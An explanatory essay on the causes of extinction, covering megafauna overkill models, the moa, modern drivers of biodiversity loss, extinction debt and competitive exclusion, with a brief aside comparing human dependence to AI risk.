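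The simulation correctly predicted whether 32 of the 41 species (78%) would survive, according to Scientific American's *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction*. That is only two more than a model that killed every species would have got right. More importantly, even low levels of hunting led to mass extinction in the simulation. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who Killed the Woolly Mammoth?* reports that this happened however Alroy varied the inputs, although he tried only a fairly narrow range of human population growth rates, from 1.14% to 1.92% a year.

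In *Computer simulations of the extinction of megafauna*, Nielsen calls those growth rates absurdly fast, estimating that the world's population was growing by only 0.0087% a year at the time, about 190 times more slowly than Alroy's settlers. But a worldwide average is a poor guide to how fast a few people would multiply after entering a continent full of game. At the 0.01% a year that Nielsen recommends, a population would take nearly 7,000 years to double, whereas foraging peoples in recent times have typically grown by about 1% a year.

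Nielsen also objects that the herds in the simulation did not respond to a fast-growing human population for 500 years and then collapsed "for no apparent reason". *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations* (Surovell, 2026) suggests a reason, using a simpler model with one prey species, based on an extinct American camel that weighed about 700 kilograms. The herd starts at its carrying capacity of 100,000 and can grow by up to 14% a year. The human population starts at 100 and grows by up to 1% a year towards a limit of 10,000, and each person kills 0.75 camels a year. The camels die out after 514 years.

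Growth in the equation, rN(1 − N/K), is fastest when the herd is at half its carrying capacity, where it equals rK/4. For the camels that is 3,500 animals a year. As long as people kill fewer than that, the herd can shrink a little and then stabilize. After 240 years there are about 1,000 hunters, and more than nine-tenths of the camels remain. At around 450 years there are about 4,700 hunters, and they begin to kill more than 3,500 camels a year. From then on the herd cannot replace its losses at any size, and it dies out within about 70 years. A steadily growing population of hunters can therefore cause a sudden collapse.

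Surovell repeated the simulation with 10,000 random combinations of settings, and the prey died out in 99.1% of them. That figure is not the probability that overkill happened, because Surovell set out to simulate an extinction by overkill and see what traces it would leave. The model also makes extinction easy, since it assumes that camels are no harder to find when few are left and that each person keeps killing the same number. The prey survived when the settings combined few people and light hunting with large, fast-breeding herds.

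To imitate archaeological sampling, Surovell drew 30 random dates from the simulated camel remains and 30 from the simulated human sites. In more than half of the trials, the camels appeared to have died out before people arrived, even though the two had overlapped for five centuries in the simulation. The first settlers were so few that their earliest sites were hard to find. In the dispute over timing in North America, a gap between the last animal remains and the first human sites is therefore weak evidence that people did not cause the extinction.

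Two more criticisms of Alroy's simulation are harder to answer. Bulte and colleagues object that the people in such models are "super predators" who only hunt and have children, when real hunters could have turned to something more rewarding as herds shrank. Their own model partly addresses this by adding small game. MacPhee and Greenwood asked why the extinctions stopped if people were so deadly. In *Humans Hunted Mammals to Extinction in North America* (Gallessich, 2001), Alroy replies that moose, elk and bison had wider ranges and may have learned to avoid people because they had evolved alongside them. That is plausible, but it relies on the same naivety that nobody can observe in fossils. The simulation shows that hunting could have caused the extinctions, but researchers still disagree about whether it did.

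### The moa

The extinction of New Zealand's moa is a real case with much better dates. Moa lived long and produced few young. According to Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand’s moa*, the birds had never faced a predator as efficient as people, and they were gone within 120 years of the Polynesians' arrival in the early 14th century.

Researchers used moa eggshell from early settlements to date when hunting began, and bones found elsewhere to date when the birds died out. Archaeology Magazine's *The Arrival of People Doomed New Zealand's Moa* (2014) reports their results for the South Island. People began to hunt moa after a volcanic eruption in about 1314, the lowland birds had died out by the end of that century, and the last moa probably died by 1425. George Perry of the University of Auckland, who led a second study, gives a slightly longer timeline in Otago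 Daily Times' *Moa extinction 'rapid'*. He says that hunting left the moa critically endangered within 150 years of settlement, and that a few small populations survived in remote mountains for another 50.

A very small human population wiped out the moa. Richard Holdaway and colleagues, in *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (2014), used genetic evidence to estimate the number of founding settlers. They calculated that the population could not have passed 2,000, or about one person per 100 square kilometres, before the moa disappeared from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island. At that density, North America would have held somewhat over 200,000 people, far fewer than the million in Alroy's simulation but far more than the few thousand Nielsen considers reasonable. The moa's extinction shows that overkill doesn't need a dense human population,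 though it doesn't prove that Alroy was right about North America.

The hunters seem to have preferred the biggest birds. *Human Perceptions of Megafaunal Extinction Events Revealed by Linguistic Analysis* examined hundreds of traditional Māori sayings and the remains from 112 archaeological sites, and found that large birds appear more often than small ones in both. Small birds also appear, which is consistent with the hunters having other things to eat.

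Holdaway and colleagues attribute the moa's extinction to habitat removal as well as hunting, and Landcare Research's *New study reveals timing for rapid and widespread extinction* mentions introduced predators among the effects of human arrival. Animals on an island also have fewer places to retreat to than animals on a continent.

The loss of the moa also suggests that hunters could sometimes have seen an extinction coming. Alroy thought the losses in North America took about 1,000 years, too long for anyone living through them to realise what was happening. But moa vanished from much of the South Island within 70 to 80 years of the first hunts, VOA reported, so some people must have eaten moa as children and lived to find none left nearby. They may not have known whether the birds were gone everywhere, and a family that needed food would have had little reason to spare the few it still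 came across.

### What the mechanism requires

Hunting can wipe out a species in this way only if the animals are worth the effort of killing. A moa was worth catching, and a large animal that a deer hunter met by chance was worth spearing.

To wipe out a species, hunters must also be able to live without it. People who could eat only mammoths would have declined along with them, giving the mammoths a chance to recover. Steinhardt points out that diseases face the same limit. A pathogen that kills its only host species runs out of hosts to infect, so the pathogens that cause extinctions tend to survive for a long time outside the body or live in another, more common species. Hunters' dependence on a species protects it even if they don't care about its survival, but only for as long as they depend on it.

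AI systems don't eat and would gain little from human bodies, so hunting for food is a poor model of how AI might harm people. The point about dependence applies better. The companies that build and run AI systems still need human workers and customers, which gives people some protection as long as nothing can replace them.

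## What causes most extinctions and wildlife declines today?

Wild populations are shrinking today mainly because people take over their habitat and hunt, fish and log them. Among extinctions of the past 500 years whose causes are known, the most common contributor was invasive alien species, which people have moved to new regions where they spread and do harm. Biologists can watch many modern declines as they happen, so they have far better evidence than researchers who study mammoths, but their ranking of causes still depends on what they count.

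### Ranking the causes of recent declines

*The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues, 2022) compares five ways people harm nature: land and sea use change, direct exploitation, pollution, climate change and invasive alien species. Land and sea use change is mainly the spread and intensification of farming, and direct exploitation is mostly fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade. The review began as part of a global assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that summarises research on nature for policymakers.

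The team's database searches found 45,162 potentially useful studies, too many to examine in the time available. For each of its measures of biodiversity, the team checked the titles and abstracts of the 200 results that looked most relevant, favouring recent studies and those that several searches had returned. With 138 additions from other sources, that came to 3,822 studies. The researchers read 575 in full and took data from 163. A study qualified only if it compared at least two of the five causes. Otherwise, a cause such as climate change could have ranked higher simply because many people study it.

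Too few studies quantified the harm each cause had done, so the researchers used rankings. Suppose a study of a region's birds ranks land use first, hunting second and pollution third. That gives three pairwise comparisons, with land use ranked above hunting, land use above pollution, and hunting above pollution. In each comparison, the higher-ranked cause scores 1 and the lower-ranked cause scores 0. If they tie, each scores 0.5.

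The researchers then weighted the scores by geographic scale, counting a local assessment as 1, a regional one as 3, a continental one as 7 and a global one as 15, so that each just outweighed two from the next scale down. They also gave extra weight to measures of biodiversity that few studies had covered. They then calculated a dominance score for each cause, from 0 for one that lost every comparison to 4 for one that won them all. Beating a cause that usually won raised the score more than beating one that usually lost. They redrew the set of studies at random 10,000 times and recalculated the scores each time to see how much the ranking depended on the particular studies they had found.

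Land and sea use change ranked first among the causes, followed by direct exploitation and then pollution. The difference between the top two was not statistically significant (p = 0.92), so they are better treated as tied. Both ranked significantly above climate change and invasive species. On land, land use change ranked clearly above exploitation. It also ranked first in fresh water, followed by pollution. In the oceans, exploitation, mainly fishing, ranked first and climate change second.

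According to the European Commission, the 2019 IPBES global assessment names the same leading causes for land, fresh water and the sea, although it ranks changes in land and sea use second in the oceans. The assessment and the 2022 paper draw on the same review, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The order also depends on which aspect of nature a study measures. For the size of species' populations, land use change ranked first and climate change last. For the mix of species living in a place, climate change ranked first and exploitation fourth. Nearly 30% of the head-to-head comparisons contradicted the overall ranking. Jaureguiberry and colleagues add that exploitation may rank highly for population size partly because researchers focus more on populations that people exploit. Most of the studies covered only the period since 1970, so they provide little evidence about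 earlier extinctions.

Exploitation ranks slightly ahead of habitat loss when threats are counted by how many populations they affect. *Halting predicted vertebrate declines requires tackling multiple drivers of biodiversity loss* examined records of 3,129 populations from 1,281 vertebrate species. Exploitation affected 30.6% of the populations, habitat loss 27.2% and invasive species 5.7%, while 20% faced no threat. A common threat may still do less damage than a rare one.

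The most widely used source on threats to species is the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which grades species by their risk of extinction. *LIFE*, a paper on mapping the effects of land use on extinctions, cites the Red List as showing that agriculture threatens 70% of land vertebrate species and logging threatens 46%. The figures overlap because a species can face both threats. *LIFE* treats logging as a form of land use change, whereas Jaureguiberry and colleagues count it as direct exploitation. Land use change and direct exploitation are the top two causes, and they are so close that the classification of logging alone could decide which ranks first.

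### Extinctions since 1500

Red List assessors record the causes they consider likely for each extinction, and several teams have counted how often each cause appears. *Alien species as a driver of recent extinctions* (Bellard, Cassey and Blackburn, 2016) did this for plants, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. The University of Adelaide reported that alien species were the second most common cause overall, just behind overexploitation. Among vertebrates as a group, they were the most common cause.

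*Alien versus native species as drivers of recent extinctions* (Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi, 2019) used newer data and added the remaining animal groups, including snails and spiders. Its list of 935 species included some that are only possibly extinct and some that survive only in captivity or cultivation. Alien species now ranked first, contributing to 33.4% of the 782 animal extinctions and 25.5% of the 153 plant extinctions. Hunting and harvesting together contributed to 18.8% of the animal extinctions and 23.5% of the plant extinctions.

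The addition of snails probably explains part of the change. People introduced the predatory rosy wolfsnail to islands across the South Pacific to control the giant African land snail, another introduced species. The wolfsnail ate native snails instead, and biologists hold it directly responsible for the extinction of at least 134 species. If all of these are on the 2019 list, this one predator contributed to about half of the animal extinctions that involved alien species.

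The percentages also depend on how researchers treat missing information. Assessors had listed no cause for 461 of the 935 species. When Blackburn and colleagues left those out, the share involving alien species rose to 63%. A later IPBES report, *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023), similarly found that invasive species had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and were the only known cause of 16%.

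The higher figures are based on the assumption that the unexplained extinctions had much the same causes as the explained ones, but there are reasons to doubt this. Little written evidence exists for species that vanished more than a century ago, and assessors sometimes list only the most likely cause. It is also easier to attribute an extinction to rats that still live on an island than to a change in vegetation that nobody recorded.

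A single extinction can have different kinds of causes. *Marine conservation palaeobiology* attributes the loss of Steller's sea cow to overhunting, but the Red List also implicates the purple sea urchin. People had hunted the sea otters that ate the urchins, so the urchins multiplied and stripped away much of the kelp that the sea cows ate. Otter hunting may therefore have reduced the sea cows' food supply while people were also hunting the sea cows themselves.

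Some extinctions are missing from these tallies. The University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Island land snails’ extinction rates as high as 80% or more* describes shells preserved in soil for centuries, from species that died out before any scientist recorded them. The IUCN is also slow to declare a species extinct, because a premature announcement can end the searches and funding that might have saved it. Shankar Sivarajan, replying to Raemon's LessWrong question *How many species has humanity driven extinct?* (2025), counted 927 species that the IUCN classed as extinct. Another 1,381 were probably extinct but still listed as critically endangered.

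### Islands, continents and the change over time

Invasive species figure in many recorded extinctions largely because so many of those extinctions happened on islands. Wiens and Saban (2025) report in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* that about a fifth of species live only on islands, but islands account for 76% of the 102 genera that have disappeared since 1500. Many island animals, like the moa, were unused to the predators that arrived and had nowhere to retreat.

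In a second study the same year, Kristen Saban and John Wiens of the University of Arizona examined 912 extinct species. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) reports that nearly two-thirds of them lived only on islands, almost a quarter of those in Hawaii. Invasive species were the most frequent cause of extinction on islands, and habitat loss was the most frequent on continents. Three-quarters of the continental extinctions were in rivers and lakes, so even on the mainland, few recorded extinctions were in forests or grasslands.

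Saban and Wiens also found that extinctions among plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about 100 years ago. Since then, habitat loss has become a more common cause, while overharvesting and invasive species have become less common ones. They compared past extinctions with current IUCN threat levels for 163,000 species and found that a group's past losses only weakly predicted how threatened it is now. Stolte (2025) writes in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* that most of the threatened species live on the mainland and face habitat destruction.

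Causes have changed on islands too, so the move from islands to continents is only part of the explanation. In *Insular threat associations within taxa worldwide*, Leclerc, Courchamp and Bellard (2018) compared 249 extinct island species with 4,127 threatened ones, counting every link between a species and a cause in the Red List. Invasive species made up 50.2% of the links for extinct species, hunting and other exploitation 24.1%, and cultivation 12.6%. For threatened species, exploitation made up 22.4%, cultivation 22.3%, and invasive species 16.0%. Extinct species had an average of 1.5 recorded causes each, and threatened species had 2.6.

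Leclerc and colleagues suggest that the species most vulnerable to invaders may have died out first, leaving survivors that cope better with rats and cats. Alternatively, they suggest, the difference may come from poor records, since an assessor can list several pressures on a living bird but perhaps only one for a bird last seen in 1850. Habitat loss also tends to kill off species slowly, so many of the species it will eventually eliminate still count as threatened rather than extinct.

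The table shows how the leading cause varies with the measure.

| Measure | Leading cause | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Many indicators of biodiversity, mostly since 1970 | Land and sea use change, statistically level with direct exploitation | Jaureguiberry and colleagues |
| The same indicators, oceans only | Direct exploitation | Jaureguiberry and colleagues |
| Threats to monitored vertebrate populations | Exploitation (30.6%), just ahead of habitat loss (27.2%) | *Halting predicted vertebrate declines* |
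| Threats to living land vertebrates | Agriculture (70% of species) | *LIFE* |
| Threats to living island species | Exploitation and cultivation, almost level | Leclerc and colleagues |
| Extinctions since 1500, plants and four vertebrate groups | Overexploitation, just ahead of alien species | Bellard and colleagues |
| Extinctions since 1500, all animals and plants | Alien species (33.4% of animals, 25.5% of plants) | Blackburn and colleagues |
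| Extinctions on islands, past 500 years | Invasive alien species | Stolte |
| Extinctions on continents, past 500 years | Habitat loss | Stolte |

### Killing or resource capture?

None of these studies sorts causes into direct killing and resource capture, but most of their categories fit one or the other. Hunting and fishing are direct killing. Clearing a forest for crops is resource capture, at least for the animals that lived there. Logging is both, because it kills the trees and takes the habitat of everything that lived in them.

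Roy and colleagues attribute 27% of all documented effects of invasive species on native species to changes in the ecosystem, such as in soil or water, 24% to competition and 18% to predation. But *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* concludes that alien predators are far more likely than alien competitors to wipe out a native species. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* reports that invasive species have driven birds extinct mainly by eating adults, eggs and chicks, with rats, cats and the brown tree snake among the most damaging.

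Direct killing therefore played a larger part in the extinctions of the last 500 years than the word "invasive" might suggest, though animals that people had brought with them did much of the killing. The rats were looking for food, and the sailors who carried them usually didn't know they were aboard. In current declines, resource capture matters at least as much as killing, and on land it matters more.

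### How often did people mean to exterminate a species?

People have sometimes set out to get rid of a species, and the best-known example is the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator. Sheep farmers in Tasmania blamed it for killing their stock, and the Tasmanian government paid bounties on more than 2,000 of them between 1888 and 1909. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in 1936. Disease and habitat loss may also have contributed to its extinction.

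Four other extinct species have a similar history. Settlers in the Falkland Islands poisoned the Falkland Islands wolf to protect their sheep, after fur traders had killed many. Goat herders on a Mexican island shot and poisoned the Guadalupe caracara, a bird of prey. Farmers in the United States shot Carolina parakeets in their orchards, although people also killed the birds for their feathers and cut down the forests where they lived. In the Seychelles, farmers killed the local parakeet to protect their maize.

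This list contains two mammals and three birds. The Royal Society's *Past and future decline and extinction of species* reports 113 known or presumed extinctions of mammals and 181 of birds since 1500. Deliberate extermination contributed to at least 5 of these 294 extinctions, or 1.7%. If the list omits two cases for every one it includes, the share would be about 5%. A reasonable estimate for mammals and birds is between 2% and 5%. The share for all animals is probably lower, because people have rarely had a reason to persecute animals such as rare island snails.

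This estimate is rough, and the available data can't improve it much. The Red List puts persecution under "biological resource use", along with hunting for food and logging, and published tallies usually report only that broad category. Biological resource use contributed to 18.8% of the animal extinctions in the count by Blackburn and colleagues, so persecution can't have contributed to more than that, except among species with no listed cause. There is also less evidence of why people killed animals than of how they did it. A farmer who shot a parakeet, for example, might have wanted to save his fruit, sell the feathers and eat the bird.

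The estimate also covers only the loss of whole species. People have exterminated local populations much more often, as they did with wolves and prairie dogs, but a species that loses most of its range this way doesn't count as extinct.

Most species that people have wiped out were never the target of deliberate extermination. Such efforts are rare, but they often succeed when people are willing to pay for them. IPBES's *Biological invasions on islands* counts 1,550 documented attempts over the last century to eradicate an invasive population from an island, on 998 islands, with reported success in 88% of cases. Conservationists have removed rats, cats, rabbits and goats this way. These populations were often small and couldn't escape, which made them easier to eradicate than populations spread across a continent.

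### Forest loss and killing in Borneo

Resource capture and killing can combine to reduce a species, as with the Bornean orangutan. Maria Voigt and colleagues estimated in 2018 that Borneo had lost about 148,500 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. Numbers fell fastest where companies had cleared the forest, mostly for plantations. But most of the orangutans lost had lived in forest that was still standing, some of it selectively logged, because most orangutans had lived there at the start. Clearance alone can't account for those losses, and the researchers pointed to killing as a likely reason. Some villagers hunt orangutans for food, and some farmers kill those that feed on crops.

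A hunted population has a stable size of N = K(1 − h/r), which shows why forest loss and killing are so dangerous together. Forest loss lowers the carrying capacity K, and killing raises the hunting rate h. Orangutans have a tiny growth rate r because females usually give birth only once every seven or eight years. As an illustration, suppose that r is 0.02, or 2% a year, and that the forest can support 10,000 animals.

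The orangutan population settles at 5,000 if people clear half of the forest and kill no orangutans, or if they leave the forest alone but kill 1% of the animals each year. If they do both, it settles at 2,500, because each pressure halves what the other leaves. But clearance can also raise the hunting rate, because logging roads let hunters in and hungry orangutans wander into fields. If clearance raises the killing to 2% a year, the hunting rate h equals the population's maximum growth rate r, and the population eventually dies out even though half of the forest is still there.

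The best regional figures on the combined effect of deforestation and exploitation are for birds. *Combined impacts of deforestation and wildlife trade on tropical biodiversity* studied forest species in Sundaland, the part of Southeast Asia that includes Borneo, Sumatra and Java. For 77 species that people catch and sell, it estimated an average decline of 15.3% from deforestation alone and 51.9% from both causes together. An estimate based only on satellite images of the forest would therefore have missed most of the decline. Exploitation was the larger cause for 58 of the 77 species.

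The trappers wanted the birds, and the villagers who eat orangutans want the meat. The farmers have a different motive. An orangutan deep in the forest does a farmer no harm, but once a plantation has replaced its feeding grounds and it starts eating young oil palms, the farmer has a reason to want it gone. The hostility then results from the resource capture, and a record that lists only "killing" would leave out that cause.

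## How does a species die out when a newcomer takes its habitat or food?

A species can die out even when much of its habitat remains and nobody is killing it. The orangutan equation doesn't show this, because in it a species that nobody hunts disappears only when the last of its forest does. Many species live in separate patches, such as ponds, woods or meadows. A hard winter or bad luck wipes them out in one patch or another, and they survive only because animals or seeds from occupied patches keep reaching the empty ones. When people destroy a patch, the species loses both a place to live and a source of colonists for other patches.

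### How much habitat a species needs

A standard model tracks the share of patches that a species occupies:

dp/dt = cp(1 − D − p) − mp

Here p is the occupied share of all the original patches, D is the share that people have destroyed, and t is time in years. The colonisation rate c is the number of patches that colonists from one occupied patch would settle each year if all the others were intact and empty. The local extinction rate m is the fraction of occupied patches in which the species dies out each year. The term (1 − D − p) is the share of patches that are intact but empty, which are the only ones colonists can settle.

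The occupied share stops changing when new settlements balance local extinctions. Setting dp/dt to zero and dividing by p gives c(1 − D − p) = m, which rearranges to:

p = 1 − D − m/c

The occupied share therefore falls to zero once D reaches 1 − m/c. Suppose that m/c is 0.3. In an untouched landscape, the species occupies 70% of the patches and the other 30% are empty at any given time. If people destroy half of the patches, it settles in 20% of the original number, or two-fifths of those that remain. If they destroy 70%, it dies out, although 30% of its habitat remains. The species needed the empty patches to replace those where it kept dying out, though a developer who surveyed the landscape beforehand might have thought they were spare.

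The 30% figure depends on the model's assumptions that all patches are alike and equally easy for colonists to reach. A species might manage with less if people clear one side of a region and leave the other whole, because the surviving patches are close together, but it might need more if they leave small fragments far apart.

### Extinction debt

Extinction can come long after the habitat destruction that caused it. Suppose that a species has 1,000 patches, with c = 0.1 and m = 0.03, and that people destroy 750 of them at random, just past the threshold of 700. At first the species occupies 175 of the remaining 250 patches, the same proportion as before. It occupies about 77 after 50 years, 45 after 100, 20 after 200 and 3 after 500. A biologist who visited soon after the clearing would find the species in most of the places where it could live and would have little reason to think it was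 doomed.

The ecologist David Tilman and colleagues called the delayed loss of species after habitat destruction an extinction debt in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (1994). They modelled many species that share the same patches of habitat and can coexist because those better at holding a patch are worse at reaching new ones. Surprisingly, the model predicted that habitat destruction eliminates the best competitors first.

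The patch equation shows why. It applies unchanged to the best competitor, because no other species can push that competitor out of a patch. The best competitor colonises slowly, so its m/c is high and its threshold is low. If it originally occupied 20% of the patches, then m/c is 0.8, and destroying 20% of the habitat is enough to eventually drive it extinct. It may still be the most abundant species in the remaining fragments, so abundance is poor evidence that a species is safe. Tilman and colleagues also found that the more fragmented a habitat already is, the more extinctions a further loss causes.

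Extinction debts are hard to observe because the extinctions haven't happened yet. One method is to check whether past conditions in a place predict its number of species better than present conditions do. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* did this for 147 remnants of European grassland. For long-lived plants that specialise in grassland, the past layout of the landscape predicted the number of species better than the current layout did, which suggests that more of these species will disappear even if no more grassland is lost. Specialist butterflies, which live much shorter lives, showed no sign of a debt over about 40 years, apparently because the species that were going to disappear had already done so.

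Large populations also take longer to die out. Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups*, combined many records of extinctions after habitat loss and estimated how long half of the doomed species take to disappear. For mammals, birds, reptiles and plants, this time rose roughly with the square root of the average number of individuals per species before the loss. Populations 100 times as large would therefore last about ten times as long. But the delay can be short even for plants. *Unprecedented plant species loss after a decade in fragmented subtropical Chaco Serrano* reports heavy losses within ten years in South American forest fragments.

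### From area to number of species

Conservationists often want to know how many species a region will lose, and few species have been studied well enough to estimate c and m. They use a rule of thumb instead, based on the observation that larger areas contain more species:

S = cA^z

In this formula, S is the number of species and A is the area. The constant c depends on the region and the kind of organism, and is unrelated to colonisation. The exponent z describes how steeply the number of species rises with area, and is typically about 0.25.

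When an area shrinks, c cancels out, and the share of species that survives equals the share of the area that remains, raised to the power z. If people clear half of a forest that contains 1,000 species found nowhere else, the rule predicts that 0.5^0.25, or 84%, will survive and about 160 will die out. If they clear 90%, it predicts a loss of about 440. Clearing the first half of the forest therefore eliminates far fewer species than clearing the second half.

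In 2011 the ecologists Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell objected that this method overestimates extinctions. To draw the curve of species against area, a surveyor starts with a small plot, enlarges it, and adds each species to the list when they find its first individual. But a species dies out only when it loses its last individual. Suppose a bird nests only in two distant valleys. The surveyor counts it on reaching the nearer valley, but a logging company would have to clear both to eliminate it. It generally takes less area to find a species than to eliminate it, so running the curve backwards to estimate losses from shrinking habitat predicts too many extinctions.

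A reply on the blog Southern Fried Science argues that He and Hubbell calculated how many species would be extinct the morning after the clearing, which is "not many". Many of the survivors would die out later because their populations had become too small or too isolated. This is a fair point, but it makes the rule hard to test, since its defenders can count any species that has not disappeared as part of the extinction debt. The European grasslands are better evidence for this debt because that study did not rely on the rule. The species-area rule therefore gives a rough estimate of eventual losses, but a poor estimate of how many species have already died out.

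### Two species and one food supply

A newcomer can also leave the habitat standing and eat what the incumbents eat. Ecologists usually describe this kind of competition with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which extend the model of a single population by adding the burden that each species places on the other:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + aN₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + bN₁)/K₂)

N₁ is the number of incumbents and N₂ the number of newcomers. Each species has its own growth rate r and carrying capacity K. The coefficient a measures how much one newcomer takes from the incumbents. If a is 0.5, two newcomers use up as much of the incumbents' food as one more incumbent would. The coefficient b measures one incumbent's effect on the newcomers in the same way.

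The newcomers are certain to eliminate the incumbents if two conditions hold:

aK₂ > K₁ and bK₁ < K₂

The first inequality means that a full population of newcomers leaves too little of the shared resource for even a few incumbents to increase. The second means that a full population of incumbents still leaves enough for a few newcomers to increase. When both hold, newcomers can establish themselves among the incumbents, and the incumbents can't return once they are displaced. This is competitive exclusion, in which one of two species that depend on the same limited resource disappears.

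When two species have identical needs, a small advantage is enough for one to displace the other. If a and b are both 1, and a lake could support 1,000 incumbents or 1,200 newcomers because the newcomers need slightly less food, both conditions hold and the incumbents die out. If the species share only part of their diet, so that a and b are both 0.5, the incumbents fall to about 530 and coexist with about 930 newcomers. If each species harms the other more than it harms itself, so that aK₂ > K₁ and bK₁ > K₂, the species with the larger starting population wins, which usually favours the incumbents.

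Exclusion happens readily in the laboratory. In *An axiomatic theory for interaction between species in ecology*, Flores describes the classic experiment, which the biologist Georgy Gause published in 1934. Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria, in tubes of liquid. Each species thrived alone, but when they shared a tube, *P. aurelia* survived and *P. caudatum* dwindled to extinction. In experiments with two species of flour beetle in the 1950s, one species always disappeared. Temperature and humidity usually determined which one, but in intermediate conditions it was a matter of chance. Two kinds of diatom, a microscopic alga, could coexist in some mixtures of silicate and phosphate but not in others.

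Outside the laboratory, conditions rarely stay the same long enough for one species to eliminate another. Stevenson (2022), in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, simulated two species that looked for the same food on a grid of 2,500 cells and differed only in how readily they bred. In a permanent summer, ten fast-breeding invaders always eliminated the 100 slow-breeding residents, after an average of 654 generations, while a somewhat slower-breeding invader took 1,223. When summers alternated with winters, the two species could coexist under a narrow range of conditions. The slow breeders entered the winter with more stored food and the fast breeders recovered sooner afterwards, so neither eliminated the other before the season changed.

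### Predators, diseases and competitors

The record of invasive species fits the theory only partly. As the ecologist Mark Davis pointed out in 2003, introduced competitors on their own have caused few known extinctions. Far more extinctions involve introduced predators. Predatory mammals, mainly cats, rats and dogs, have contributed to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species.

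Gurevitch and Padilla (2004), in *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?*, examined the threats to 602 imperilled American plants affected by alien species. Only 4% faced alien plants without also facing alien grazers or direct damage to their habitat. We would expect many more such cases if competition from alien plants were a main cause of decline. Weeds often spread on land that people or pigs have already disturbed, so the disturbance can cause both the weeds and the decline. An invader, they wrote, might finish off a species already in decline, or might just be present as the species dies out from other causes.

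An earlier edition of the global Red List included 113 animal species threatened by alien predators or grazers and 37 threatened by alien competitors. Among plants, competition was the more common threat, affecting 100 species, compared with 48 for predators or grazers. But a threatened species does not necessarily go extinct. In Madagascar, for example, strawberry guava has changed which plants grow in some disturbed rainforests without eliminating any native plant species there.

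Their wider claim, that fewer than 2% of recorded extinctions involved alien species, was wrong. A few months later, Clavero and García-Berthou pointed out in *Invasive species are a leading cause of animal extinctions* that assessors had filled in the relevant field for only 39 of the 762 extinct species. Reading the entries one by one, they found many more extinctions that involved invasive species. This doesn't strengthen the case that competition causes extinctions, though, because the new tally did not separate competitors from predators, and the example they gave was a bird on Lord Howe Island whose population collapsed after black rats arrived.

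Researchers also dispute the evidence against predators. *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions* questions whether these two predators caused Australia's mammal extinctions. Its most compelling evidence that they did is that losses tended to occur among mammals of the size they hunt, in the dry regions where they can be most common. Woinarski, Legge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*, maintain that controlling introduced predators "remains essential" there.

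Competitors rarely drive other species extinct, and a common explanation is that every species has to make trade-offs. A plant that puts more into its seeds, for example, has less left for roots and leaves. No species can be best at everything, so a new arrival usually coexists with the species already there. Fossils support this. When land bridges or other natural changes let many species move to new continents at once, competition caused few extinctions, if any.

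Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018) argue in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* that people can free a species from these trade-offs. Gardeners and farmers keep planting it, so it doesn't have to spread by itself. In Florida, storm water carries seeds of the Mexican petunia from gardens into nearby floodplain forests, where the plant forms dense stands that displace native plants. People also move species without their diseases. On average, European plants that have settled in the United States carry 84% fewer kinds of fungus there than in Europe.

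Catford and colleagues added a steady supply of outside seeds to the patch model. They simulated 20 coexisting species and treated the tenth-best competitor as the invader. Without the added seeds, it coexisted with the other 19. As more seeds arrived, it eliminated three of them, then five, then seven. The eliminated species were all weaker competitors than the invader, and they died out only after a long decline. When the supply was temporary, most populations eventually recovered.

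The simulation shows that a competitor could cause extinctions, but it doesn't show that many competitors have. Slow decline might also explain why biologists have seen so few of these extinctions. According to *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, the extinctions caused by an invasive plant could take several hundred years to happen, and many of the worst invaders arrived more recently than that. Predators may therefore seem to cause more extinctions than competitors partly because they cause them sooner. If so, the real difference is smaller than it appears, but nobody yet knows by how much.

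### Red and grey squirrels

The eastern grey squirrel, introduced to Britain from North America, has replaced the native red squirrel across most of England and Wales. This is a popular example of a stronger competitor replacing a weaker one, since the two eat similar food and live in similar woods. But greys also carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely makes them ill and kills most of the reds that catch it.

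Competition alone can't explain how fast red squirrels disappeared. Chantrey, Dale and colleagues (2014) note in *European red squirrel population dynamics driven by squirrelpox* that models with competition but no disease failed to reproduce the rate and pattern of the decline in Norfolk. According to *Novel Host-Related Virulence Factors Are Encoded by Squirrelpox Virus*, modelling suggests that grey squirrels replace reds up to 25 times faster when the greys carry the virus.

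Chantrey and colleagues followed a squirrelpox outbreak on the Merseyside coast, one of the last places in England with many red squirrels. Volunteers walked fixed routes every March and October and counted red and grey squirrels, while a laboratory examined dead ones for the virus. The red population was fairly stable until autumn 2007, then fell by 87% in about 18 months. Over the same period, confirmed cases rose from about six a year to more than 70. Blood tests suggested that around 8% of the reds exposed to the virus had survived it. The red population's growth rate fell as squirrelpox cases rose, but the number of greys had no detectable effect on it.

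Merseyside was a poor place to look for competition, however, because wardens had been removing grey squirrels to protect the red squirrels, and reds outnumbered greys on the routes by about seven to one on average. Mainland Europe is a better test because it has no squirrelpox. *An Opportunistic Assessment of the Impact of Squirrelpox Disease Outbreaks* says that greys there cause reds to decline by competing for food, although in Italy greys also infect reds with a parasitic worm that lowers their survival. Greys can therefore displace reds without the virus, but much more slowly.

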